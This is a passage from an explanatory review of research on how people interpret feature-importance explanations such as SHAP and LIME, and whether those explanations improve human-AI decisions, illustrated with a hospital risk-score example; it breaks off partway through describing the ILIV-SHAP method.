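Questions with right and wrong answers reveal people's mistakes but not how they arrive at them. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while working out what a model would predict, a task known as forward simulation. The students saw five attributes of a case, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity, and chose between two labels. After each answer, they learned the model's actual prediction.

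Each student worked with two of three displays. One had no explanation. Another showed signed attribution scores, with colours for the two labels. The third showed unsigned importance. To produce it, the researchers kept the scores that supported the model's prediction and set the rest to zero. A long unsigned bar for alcohol meant that alcohol had mattered, but the student had to work out which label it had supported.

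With signed scores, all the students ended up adding the bars for each label and choosing the label with the larger total. Some did this roughly, by looking only at the longest bars or counting the blue ones, and paid attention to the short bars only when the totals were close.

Students who saw unsigned scores used three strategies. Some used the long bars to decide which attributes to look at, then tried to remember a case with similar values. Others guessed each bar's direction from earlier cases, then added the bars up as if they were signed. A few ignored the attributes and looked for patterns in the bars alone. One student decided that the answer was type 1 whenever the bar for "vinegar taint" was longer than the bar for alcohol. This is a poor rule because an input's importance depends on its value. A patient's lactate bar, for example, can be long because the lactate is dangerously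 high or because it is reassuringly normal.

Some students stopped using the unsigned bars and went back to watching one or two attributes that seemed to matter in general, as students did when they had no explanation.

To see how common these strategies are, the researchers gave a similar task to 335 people online, using data on wine, forests and incomes. They wrote a small program for each strategy and found which program best matched each person's answers. The table shows the results for people reading unsigned importance, with the range across the three datasets.

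| What the person appeared to do with unsigned bars | Share |
|---|---|
| Guess each bar's direction and add them up | 37–39% |
| Ignore the bars and watch a fixed few attributes | 22–35% |
| Use the long bars to choose which attributes to compare with past cases | 18–37% |
| Look for patterns in the bars alone | 3–7% |

Guessing the directions of the scores and adding them up gave the most correct answers, and ignoring the bars generally gave the fewest. Everyone who saw signed scores matched the adding strategy, except people who seemed to answer at random. Across the whole study, random answering was the best match for 14.2% of participants.

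The researchers inferred these shares from 18 answers per session, using programs that could represent only the strategies that 20 students had happened to use. The sample also makes people in general look better at reading the scores than they are, because the researchers excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check after the tutorial. Those people were a third of everyone who took it, and on a ward they would still be reading the display.

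The comparison is a good reason for designers to keep the sign on each score. Many displays that list "top factors" or percentages leave it out, so a doctor has to decide whether "age 42%" raised or lowered the prediction for her patient.

### Can people predict the model?

Forward simulation also gives a simple measure of whether explanations help people understand a model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used it to test five kinds of explanation on text and tables. They found clear benefits in very few cases, including LIME on tabular data. Rawshan and colleagues note that Hase and Bansal suggested, but did not test, that the results were poor because the explanations were bad or because people could not remember so many examples.

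Later results are mixed. Rawshan and colleagues cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which SHAP explanations worsened people's understanding. In their own larger study, people shown signed scores predicted the model's answers better than people shown no explanation, and slightly better than people shown unsigned ones, though the details varied between datasets.

When people can see the signed scores while predicting a model's output, their success shows little about what they understood. They can get the prediction by adding the SHAP bars to the reference value, even if the bars are labelled "X" and "Y". Doing this sum would not help a doctor who already has the prediction on her screen.

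The larger study also included a better test, in which participants predicted the model's answers for cases shown without the explanation bars. Those who had practised with explanations generally did better than those who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the model that they could use later. But only 32% to 65% of the people who had practised with signed scores still seemed to be adding up contributions once the bars were gone, and the others went back to watching a few attributes.

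All of this work used five attributes, far fewer than the 31 in the Deterioration Index. When the researchers used their programs to simulate readers working with up to nine attributes, signed scores became more useful as the number of attributes grew. They present this as a hypothesis to test with real people.

### Testing the bars against one's own beliefs

A doctor judging a patient will read the feature-importance bars with her own opinion of the case in mind. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) recorded how 26 people did this in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. The participants were highly educated, and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

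Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the cases again with the model's prediction and thought aloud as they decided. Eight cases came with LIME scores, and the other eight came with two similar past cases and their true outcomes. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong on six of the 16.

People with a strong opinion about the answer gave the explanation little weight. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. When the model's prediction matched their opinion, these people decided quickly and sometimes did not look at the explanation.

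People studied the explanation most closely when they had no firm opinion, which is when they were least able to judge it. One participant spent a long time on the bars for an unfamiliar occupation, remarked that the result "doesn't seem unbelievable to me", and followed the model. The bars had given this person no reason to think the prediction was either right or wrong. A junior doctor who has rarely seen patients like the one being treated is in the same position.

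When people did examine the bars, they compared them with their own ideas about what should matter. Two participants thought age should count more than education in predicting income. Another saw that a heatmap highlighted "university" in a biography but not "adjunct", and concluded that the person was probably not a professor. An explanation can expose an error in this way, but here that depended on the participant knowing what an adjunct is.

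People can also use prior knowledge to explain away signs that a model may be wrong. When the model predicted "professor" and the heatmap highlighted medical words, one participant was puzzled at first, then realised the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction. That inference may have been good, but someone who can always think of a story to fit the highlighted words will never see them as evidence against the model.

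Heatmaps had a further problem because they overlaid the evidence. One participant described scanning the pink words and then the blue ones instead of reading more of the text, and another said the highlights made them "think less". People found it easier to form their own view first when the display showed similar past cases, since these appeared separately from the case they were judging.

Chen and colleagues report that LIME increased overreliance and did not improve accuracy. The participants were probably more careful than a busy doctor, because they had to explain their thinking to a researcher who was watching.

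Some participants also changed their own beliefs about a feature after seeing how the model used it. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this directly in *Expl(AI)ned*, in which people made paid decisions without the model, with only its prediction, or with its prediction and a feature-based explanation. Lay people played an investment game, and property professionals estimated the listing prices of real German apartments.

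The explanations changed both how people weighed the information in front of them and what they believed about the world. People accepted what the explanations showed more readily when it agreed with what they already thought, so mistaken beliefs could survive and even grow stronger. People also applied their new beliefs to related tasks. These results are less encouraging than Noti and colleagues' assumption that people learn the correct weight of whatever information they use.

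This kind of learning is risky because equally accurate models can give features quite different importance scores. If the vendor happens to supply a model that ranks age above lactate, the doctor might start to see age as the more dangerous sign, even in patients the model has never assessed.

### What clinicians' ratings can show

In many evaluations, researchers skip these questions and ask users whether they like the explanation. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that estimates the risk of decompensation, a dangerous worsening of heart failure. Each saw the same prediction for the same patient, based on seven clinical measurements, with three explanations: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals, and an Anchors rule, which has the form "if these inputs have these values, the model will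 usually predict this".

Most interviewees preferred the SHAP chart and found its graphics intuitive. They liked the counterfactuals because these suggested possible actions, although Haas and colleagues warn that using them to choose treatment requires care. They found Anchors too superficial, yet an Anchors rule comes closest to the logical idea of a sufficient set of inputs, which a SHAP chart does not show. These preferences are evidence about which display the interviewees would want to use, but have no bearing on which describes the model best.

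Smaller studies have had similar findings. Haas and colleagues describe one in which ten clinicians reviewed predictions of COVID-19 hospitalisation and favoured SHAP because it seemed simple. In another, 11 clinicians discussed an invented intensive care dataset and liked SHAP because it was easy to interpret. A survey comparing two kinds of heatmap for chest X-rays had 26 participants, only eight of them radiologists. These studies are too small to estimate reliably how many clinicians prefer a method, but they agree well enough that the preference for SHAP is probably real.

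A larger panel would show only how widespread the preference for SHAP is. The studies of comprehension give two reasons to be wary of that preference. Clinicians say they like SHAP because it is easy, but Xuan and colleagues' participants over-interpreted the easiest explanations most. Clinicians in the panel of ten also tended to rate the explanations they found more understandable as more actionable. A doctor who finds a SHAP chart actionable may therefore be making the same mistake as the 91%.

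People's ratings of a chart can help a designer discover that it is confusing. In Collaris and colleagues' experiments, people who found a chart more informative also answered more questions about it correctly, and the force plot did badly on both measures. Ratings are much weaker evidence about whether an explanation is useful for anything else. In Hase and Bansal's study, ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped people anticipate the model's behaviour.

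In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared common methods of evaluating AI explanations with people's performance on actual decisions, using two online experiments and a think-aloud study. One such method was a proxy task, in which people used the explanation to predict what the AI would decide. The results did not predict how well people performed when they made the decision themselves with the AI's help. People's trust and preference ratings did not predict their performance on the decision task either, even when they gave those ratings after doing it.

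To predict a model's output, a person should follow the importance scores even when they point to a wrong answer, but to make a good decision, she has to notice when following them would be a mistake. A display that is excellent for predicting the model could therefore make good decisions harder.

Medical research often lacks even the weaker kinds of evidence. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies that used explanation methods. Almost half did not evaluate the explanations, and only 11% drew on feedback from health professionals.

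A hospital could learn more about how staff read the scores from a short quiz than from a satisfaction survey. It could show staff the display for a past patient and ask what would happen to the score if one input rose, whether an input with no bar is missing from the model, and how sure they are of each answer. The questions would need to fit the hospital's own software, since readers can infer more from the direction of a bar in a logistic regression than in a model with interactions. The options should always include "The chart doesn't show that."

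## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

People could correctly answer every quiz question about a feature-importance explanation and still decide no better with it than without it. Researchers therefore test decisions directly by giving people cases with known outcomes and counting how many they get right. Most participants are lay people hired online, so researchers choose tasks that need no training, such as judging whether a review is favourable or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

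### The standard design

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical experiment with 300 people. Half judged people's incomes, and half judged whether defendants had reoffended within two years. For each task, the researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of 50. The first group saw only a description of each person, the second also saw a model's prediction, and the third saw an explanation as well. The explanation was an Anchors rule, not a set of attribution scores. Each participant judged 50 cases and learned after each answer whether it was right.

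In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the model's prediction on the income task did better than people who had no model, whether or not they also saw an explanation. The two groups with a prediction did not differ clearly from each other, so the researchers could not credit the explanation with the gain.

On the reoffending task, neither display made a clear difference. People without a model were already right 63.7% of the time, and the model was right about 69% of the time, so its predictions could help them only a little.

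Of the 200 people who saw the model's predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the model on the 50 cases they judged. Ten of them saw only the prediction, and four also saw the explanation. The experiment was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it can't rule out a small benefit.

Average accuracy can also hide two opposite effects. Suppose a model classifies 42 of 50 reviews correctly. An explanation might raise people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on those 42 reviews and lower it by 10.5 points on the other eight. Overall accuracy would stay the same, even though the explanation had made people worse at catching the model's mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

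### When the model is much better than the person

The best-known positive result comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid writers, a task that people can hardly do. The model classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. A heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the model but did not show whether each word counted toward genuine or fake.

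| What people saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heatmap raised participants' accuracy by more than 10 points compared with showing the prediction alone. However, participants who saw it followed the model on 78.7% of reviews. Following the model that often at random would have given them an accuracy of 71.2%, and they did only 1.3 points better. Their results imply that they followed about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart.

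Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that shaded words at random. People shown this heatmap followed the model's prediction on 73.4% of reviews, less often than with the real heatmap but significantly more often than with the prediction alone. The choice of highlighted words evidently accounted for only part of the real heatmap's effect.

Stating the model's accuracy as a percentage had a similar effect. People who were falsely told that the model was only 50% accurate still followed it more than people told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed the effect.

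Like a placebo in a drug trial, random highlighting shows how much of an effect comes from receiving any explanation at all. Dinu and colleagues (2020) included a placebo explanation in a large experiment on feature attributions. They found that real attributions were only marginally useful to decision-makers and sometimes led to worse decisions. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that explanations with no useful content can increase people's trust in a system. Few experiments include such a control, so many reported gains from explanations may be partly placebo effects.

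### When person and model are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tabulated eight earlier studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, and in all of them the model alone would have done better than the person and model together. In one study of income prediction, people were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with help, but the model was right 75% of the time. An explanation can look successful in such a study simply by persuading people to accept the model's answer.

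"Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?" (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations on cases where the model was about as accurate as people. The experiment had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. For the reviews, LIME heatmaps highlighted words. For the logic questions, the explanations were short arguments that the researchers wrote based on a preparation book. The comparison group saw the prediction with the model's confidence, which is a harder baseline to beat than the prediction alone.

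On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than people or the model alone. Adding a heatmap for the predicted answer gave 88%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. Phrases that a researcher had chosen by hand to support each answer also didn't significantly improve accuracy on the reviews, so poor explanations were not the only problem.

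For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, the explanation instead improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people working alone had correctly judged the book reviews that the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the model make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

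Confidence alone was very informative. The model made seven of its eight mistakes on the 25 beer reviews where it was least confident. But it was right about the other 18, so someone who rejected all 25 predictions would have corrected seven mistakes and made 18 new ones.

For these uncertain cases, the researchers also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. People then agreed with the model less often when it was unsure. This could help only if they mostly rejected wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

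The explanations would have looked more useful if judged by participants' opinions. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these adaptive highlights with hand-picked phrases found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

### Why heatmaps helped with one task and not the other

Guo and colleagues reanalysed both experiments with the framework described earlier, which compares people's gains with what an ideal reasoner could gain. On the hotel reviews, people who saw only the prediction captured about a fifth of the available improvement over guessing. Real heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points, similar past reviews by 8 and random heatmaps by 7. On the beer and book reviews, the explanations' effects ranged from −2 to +1 points.

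The reanalysis attributes the difference to how much people had left to learn. Participants could already judge most product reviews by reading them, and the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what participants' decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot study without explanations would have predicted the disappointing result.

This explains the product reviews well, but it doesn't fully explain the gain on the hotel reviews. A random heatmap contains no information about whether a review is fake, yet it produced a gain of 7 points, compared with 10 for the real heatmap. The 3-point difference is uncertain because the plausible ranges for the real heatmap (7 to 13 points) and the random one (3 to 10 points) overlap.

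How often people followed the model explains more of the pattern. People judging hotel reviews were 25 percentage points less accurate than the model when they saw only its prediction, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. People judging beer reviews were 89% accurate when they saw the model's confidence, and the model was 84% accurate, so a heatmap that persuaded them to follow every prediction would have made them less accurate.

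Even when a model is much more accurate than the people using it, an explanation improves their decisions only if it leads them to follow the model more often. In Alufaisan and colleagues' income task, the model was right about 84% of the time, and only one of the 100 people who saw its predictions did better. People could have improved their accuracy by following the model more often, but showing them Anchors rules as explanations did not lead them to do so.

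If the ward's model is more accurate than its doctors and the hospital wants them to follow it more often, telling them the model's accuracy is more honest than adding feature-importance bars. In the hotel-review experiment, telling participants the model's true accuracy worked at least as well as showing them the heatmap.

### Catching the model's mistakes

Decision-makers most need a feature-importance explanation when the model's prediction is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see the model's inputs and weights were less able to detect its large errors than those who could not.

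Alufaisan and colleagues attribute this result to information overload. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, suggest that people concentrated on the model's reasoning and paid less attention to the apartment. On either account, a doctor working out how lactate and age add up to the score might miss something strange about the patient.

The features an explanation highlights can also affect which predictions people reject. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to predict occupations from short biographies. When the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and clearly associated with gender, people overrode more of the predictions that matched gender stereotypes. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, people tended to accept such predictions, including wrong ones. The explanations did not help people tell correct predictions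 from incorrect ones in either case.

A doctor might similarly distrust a score if the longest bar in its explanation is for the patient's postcode, and trust it if the longest bar is for lactate. But either score could be right or wrong.

People's knowledge of the subject also affects how much explanations help. Wang and Yin (2021) compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting reoffending, which participants felt they knew something about, and predicting the type of forest on a piece of land, which they did not. They tested whether each explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree. Feature contributions did relatively well on the reoffending task, but many of the explanations achieved none of these aims on the forest task.

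Schemmer and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result. In their experiment, feature-importance explanations improved people's decisions by leading them to accept more of the model's correct advice, while they rejected about as much of its incorrect advice as before.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people rely too much on models partly because checking takes effort. If checking an answer is almost as hard as working it out alone, people may reasonably decide not to check. An explanation should then reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

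"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's wrong answers, on hard mazes, where checking an unexplained answer takes a lot of work. They made little difference on easy mazes, where people could easily check the answer themselves. Experiments that find no benefit may therefore have used tasks that were too easy, or explanations that didn't make checking easier.

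This is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, since they also use a maze as their example of a task where an explanation makes the answer easy to check. The disagreement is mainly about how many real tasks are like that. Detecting fake hotel reviews is not, because highlighted words can't show whether a review is fake.

Guo and colleagues' earlier objection was that an explanation can help without letting anyone check the answer. This objection rests partly on how explanations, predictions and the features of a case are related. For example, if the model tends to be wrong when a certain input has the longest bar, a person who knew this could use the bar as a warning.

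The hotel experiment supports their objection in one respect. A random heatmap can't help people verify a prediction, yet it made them more accurate, so allowing checks is not strictly the only way explanations improve decisions. However, Fok and Weld were looking for explanations that help people outperform the model, which would have required people to recognise its mistakes. The random heatmap only brought people closer to the accuracy of the model, which would have done better without them.

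### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on decisions and other tasks. On average, people and models together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Roughly half of the comparisons included explanations, which made no significant difference to this result.

This average covers many tasks and kinds of explanation, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) addressed the question more directly. According to Mishra and colleagues, it found that people performed better with a model's help, but that adding explanations to the model's predictions did not improve their performance further.

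Although the average effect is near zero, explanations did affect decisions in some of the experiments above, with gains where people knew much less than the model and losses on cases where the model was wrong. Given that average, a hospital has no good reason to expect a benefit just because a display includes an explanation.

### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Because explanations often make people more likely to follow a recommendation, some researchers have removed the recommendation and shown only evidence. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this with 302 people, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The evidence was a weight of evidence (the logarithm of a likelihood ratio) for each of six features, such as the house's age and location.

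One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. In the table, overreliance is the share of the model's wrong predictions that people agreed with, and underreliance is the share of its correct predictions that they disagreed with. The Brier score measures the error in people's stated probabilities, so lower scores are better.

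| Display | Brier score | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for every price | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the recommendation seems to have reduced overreliance, because both groups that didn't see it agreed with wrong predictions about 20 percentage points less often. Showing evidence for every price prevented much of the rise in underreliance and didn't take people any longer.

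The researchers chose 12 houses, and the model was wrong about six of them, so the experiment favoured displays that reduce reliance on the model. Compared with the recommendation group, people who saw all the evidence wrongly agreed with the model about 21 percentage points less often and wrongly disagreed about 7 points more often. When the model is wrong half the time, this means fewer mistakes overall. If people behaved the same way with a better model, and both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the advantage would disappear once the model was right about 76% of the time.

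The experiment had no group that saw only a prediction, so it can't show whether the weights of evidence were useful in themselves. The recommendation was also only partly hidden. If the three prices are equally common, the model predicts the price with the largest total weight of evidence, so people could find its prediction by adding up the bars.

In a follow-up, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for every price used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But the evidence could also mislead them. For one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive and the evidence against a high price was strong. Every participant with this display chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

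On the ward, a display like this would show the doctor the evidence for deterioration and for stability, and let her reach her own conclusion. She might think harder about the patient, but she would lose the one number that summarises 31 measurements.

### Explanations in prose

Language models can turn attribution scores into sentences, which might help people who struggle with charts. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used this method in *More Isn't Always Better*, an experiment with 348 people. They calculated SHAP scores for simple decision trees, took the three most important features for each prediction, and had GPT-4o write a short explanation. Participants predicted incomes, reoffending or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They answered first on their own, then saw advice from one, three or five models that were each right 70% of the time.

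People made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one, but five advisers did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers agreed strongly, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to agree with the majority. Wide disagreement among the advisers confused people. Making the advisers sound more human made them seem more useful on some tasks, but on average it did not affect performance.

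These results concern the number of advisers and how much they agreed. Every prediction came with a prose explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the prose helped, or whether a SHAP chart would have worked just as well.

Mishra and colleagues compared advice with and without written reasons. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model had judged each car three times, based on its photographs, its specifications and both together. All participants saw the verdict based on both. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, and some saw written reasons for whatever verdicts they were shown. The model wrote these reasons itself, so they were not translations of attribution scores and may not have described how it reached its verdicts.

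The overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars. The middle column of the table shows how accurate people would have been if they had followed the verdict as often as they actually did, but at random.

| What people saw | Followed the verdict | Accuracy if at random | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 64.9% | 57.5% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 70.0% | 60.0% | 63.1% |
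| Overall verdict with reasons | 68.9% | 59.5% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with reasons | 74.1% | 62.1% | 66.9% |

People with the fullest display were about 5 points more accurate than people with the simplest one, nearly all because they followed the verdict more often. Their ability to choose which verdicts to follow added 4 to 5 points in both groups. Every group would have been more accurate if it had followed every verdict.

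The written reasons led people to accept 74.6% of correct verdicts, up from 69.9%. People rejected 37.7% of wrong verdicts, down from 40.0%, a drop that could easily be chance. The overall improvement only narrowly met the test that the researchers had registered in advance.

Showing the separate verdicts had a clearer drawback. People accepted more of the correct advice (74.7% compared with 69.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8% compared with 41.9%). Showing them changed people's behaviour only when the two verdicts, from the photographs and the specifications, agreed. In those cases, the share of wrong advice that people rejected fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had expected people to become more careful when the verdicts differed.

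Agreement between the separate verdicts was no reason to trust the overall verdict more, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was equally accurate whether the separate verdicts agreed or not. The verdicts also came from the same language model, which saw the asking price each time, so they could share the same mistakes. The overall verdict already takes account of both the photographs and the specifications, so treating the separate verdicts as additional support for it is double counting. Two bars pointing towards higher risk could give the doctor the same false reassurance.

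Prose may have one advantage over a chart, because readers can notice when prose contradicts itself. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on incorrect answers. A language model that writes smoother explanations could remove this clue.

Chat could go further by letting the doctor question or dispute the score. Mishra and colleagues also cite a system that asks people for their opinion on each aspect of a case and then discusses the points where they disagree with the model. People relied on it more appropriately than on a conventional explanation display. However, the system also made them form their own views first, so the benefit may not have come from the conversation. To find out, researchers would have to ask everyone for their opinions, then give some people the discussion and others an ordinary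 chart.

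## Experiments in which person and model hold different evidence

In most decision experiments, the participants and the model judge the same material, such as a hotel review. Researchers do this mainly for convenience. They need cases with known outcomes, so they take a public dataset, train a model on its columns and show participants the same columns. Lay people recruited online also rarely know anything about a case beyond what is on the screen. A participant without private evidence can beat the model only by making better use of the inputs they share, which is where models tend to be strongest. A doctor, by contrast, may have evidence that the model will never receive, such as something the patient's family told her.

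Researchers can give participants evidence the model lacks by hiding some of the data columns from the model. They can also do the reverse by giving the model inputs that people can't interpret. Few experiments have done either, and most of those tested something other than attribution scores.

### Splitting the difference

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. The participants also had private evidence, which was more valuable for some products than for others. The researchers expected people to average their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. They call this naive advice weighting. If $h$ is the person's own prediction and $a$ is the algorithm's, then

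$$\text{final prediction} = w\,h + (1-w)\,a,$$

where $w$ stays the same for every product, however much the person's private evidence is worth.

One product has a public input of 50, which the algorithm uses, and a private input of 100, which only the person sees. The algorithm predicts 211 units, but the right answer is 286, so the person should add 75 units to the prediction to account for the private input. If she first guesses 240 and then averages her guess with the algorithm's prediction, she gets 225.5, which is 60.5 units too low and further off than her original guess.

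Suppose a second product has the same public input but an unremarkable private one, so the algorithm's prediction of 211 is exactly right. Suppose also that the person understands the private input perfectly but underrates the public one, which makes her guesses for both products 46 units too low. Her guess for the second product is therefore 165. The table compares five ways of combining her prediction with the algorithm's.

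| What the person does | Product 1 (right answer 286) | Product 2 (right answer 211) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her own guess | 240 | 165 | 92 |
| Copies the algorithm | 211 | 211 | 75 |
| Splits the difference | 225.5 | 188 | 83.5 |
| Keeps her guess for product 1, copies the algorithm for product 2 | 240 | 211 | 46 |
| Adds the value of the private input to the algorithm's prediction | 286 | 211 | 0 |

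With these numbers, the total error is $75 + 17w$, where $w$ is the weight she gives her own guess, so no constant weight does better than copying the algorithm. She can benefit from her private evidence only by weighting her guess differently for the two products.

In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues confirmed that people lean towards naive advice weighting, and found that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. People who do this rely too much on the algorithm when their private evidence is valuable and too little when it isn't. General advice to trust the model more, or less, would therefore correct one mistake and worsen the other. A ward doctor with this habit would move the score the same fraction of the way towards her own impression whether the family had said something alarming or nothing.

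### Telling people which inputs the model uses

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25%. People became better at judging when and how far to depart from the algorithm.

This disclosure listed the input variables without attribution scores. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that it helps even when the algorithm remains a black box. This fits the argument from probability theory that a doctor needs to know whether the score already includes a fact, not how many points that fact contributed. The result doesn't show that attribution scores would have failed, because a chart with a labelled bar for every input also shows which inputs were used, though a chart with only the top two bars does not.

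The third experiment tried to stop people from averaging at all by encouraging them to start from the algorithm's prediction and use only their private information to adjust it. Error fell by 34%. For the first product, a person would start at 211 and estimate only how much a private input of 100 adds. If she thought it added 60 units instead of 75, her final estimate would be 271, which is 15 units too low rather than 60.5. Her poor understanding of the public input would not affect the result because she would not use it. The 25% and 34% figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the extra instruction helps.

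Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) had already studied a similar question in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, for systems in which the algorithm makes the final prediction and uses a person's judgment as one of its inputs. They compared asking the person for a complete forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast to account for information that only the person had.

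If people make random errors, asking them only how much to adjust a forecast for their private evidence provably leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast. A full forecast mixes a person's private evidence with their reading of the public data, and the algorithm can't separate the two. The adjustment question helps more when people read the public data less consistently. It helps less when they are inconsistent about their private evidence, because that error affects both answers. For perfectly consistent forecasters, the two questions work equally well. Experiments with students and online workers supported these theoretical predictions.

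A hospital could put the adjustment question on the screen beside the score: "What do you know about this patient that the score does not include, and how much should it change the score?" To answer, the doctor would need an accurate list of the score's inputs, but not the feature-importance bars. She would also need to know roughly how much the family's remark should change the score, which is harder than in the demand task, where each pair of inputs has a definite right answer.

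### Prompts about what the model cannot see

A more realistic experiment had less encouraging results. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) started from field studies of people whose private evidence is hard to write down. Teachers compared a system's advice with their students' body language. Staff at a child-maltreatment hotline heard the caller's story, which was not available to the risk model, but told interviewers they weren't sure what information the model had.

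The researchers asked 664 people to predict the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. They recruited some of them from groups for home buyers and property investors. Participants saw a model's prediction and eight features of each house, such as its age, its heating and the quality of its materials. The model did not have all eight features. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each prediction, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback.

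The experiment had three conditions. In one, the practice phase made people more aware that the model lacked some relevant features. In another, people also got reminders during the test that named the features the model lacked.

People who got the reminders were more likely to base their predictions on a mixture of the model's prediction and their own judgment, but they weren't more accurate. In all three conditions, people working with the model did better than the model alone. Among people with less experience of browsing homes for sale, raising awareness only during practice made predictions worse. The reminders that named specific features reduced this harm.

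Combining the model's prediction with one's own, as the reminders encouraged, isn't always an improvement. Someone who splits the difference on every house is doing this too, and the demand experiments show how harmful that can be. The prompts also named the missing features without giving their effect on price. An experienced buyer may know roughly how much a paved driveway adds, but a beginner told only that the model has overlooked something may adjust in the wrong direction or by far too much. Holstein and colleagues did not test attribution scores, so their results can't show whether displaying them as bars would have helped.

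The finding about beginners is a reason to avoid vague warnings on the ward, such as "this score does not reflect everything about your patient". A junior doctor who read one would learn that she may override the score, but not which evidence could justify doing so.

### Scores for what the person has missed

Another approach is to change the attribution scores so that they show what the model can add to a person's judgment. In the ward's lactate-only model, the model's score adds nothing for a doctor who has already made full use of the lactate result, but it would improve the predictions of a doctor who has relied only on the family's report. The SHAP bar for lactate is the same length for both doctors, so it doesn't show this difference.

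Guo and colleagues designed a method, ILIV-SHAP, to take account of what people already know. It requires a record of the judgments people made without the model, together with the true outcomes.

1. Take the past cases for which the model made the same prediction as for this one. Work out how well an ideal reasoner could decide them from the human judgments alone.
2. Reveal some of the model's inputs and calculate the prediction that they would lead one to expect.
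3. Give the ideal reasoner this partial prediction as well as the human judgments, and record how much her payoff changes.
4. Repeat this for other sets of inputs, and use Shapley's rule to divide the change in payoff among the inputs.

In symbols, the quantity that Shapley's rule divides becomes

$$v(S) = r(\hat{y}_S;\, D^b) - r(\varnothing;\, D^b).$$

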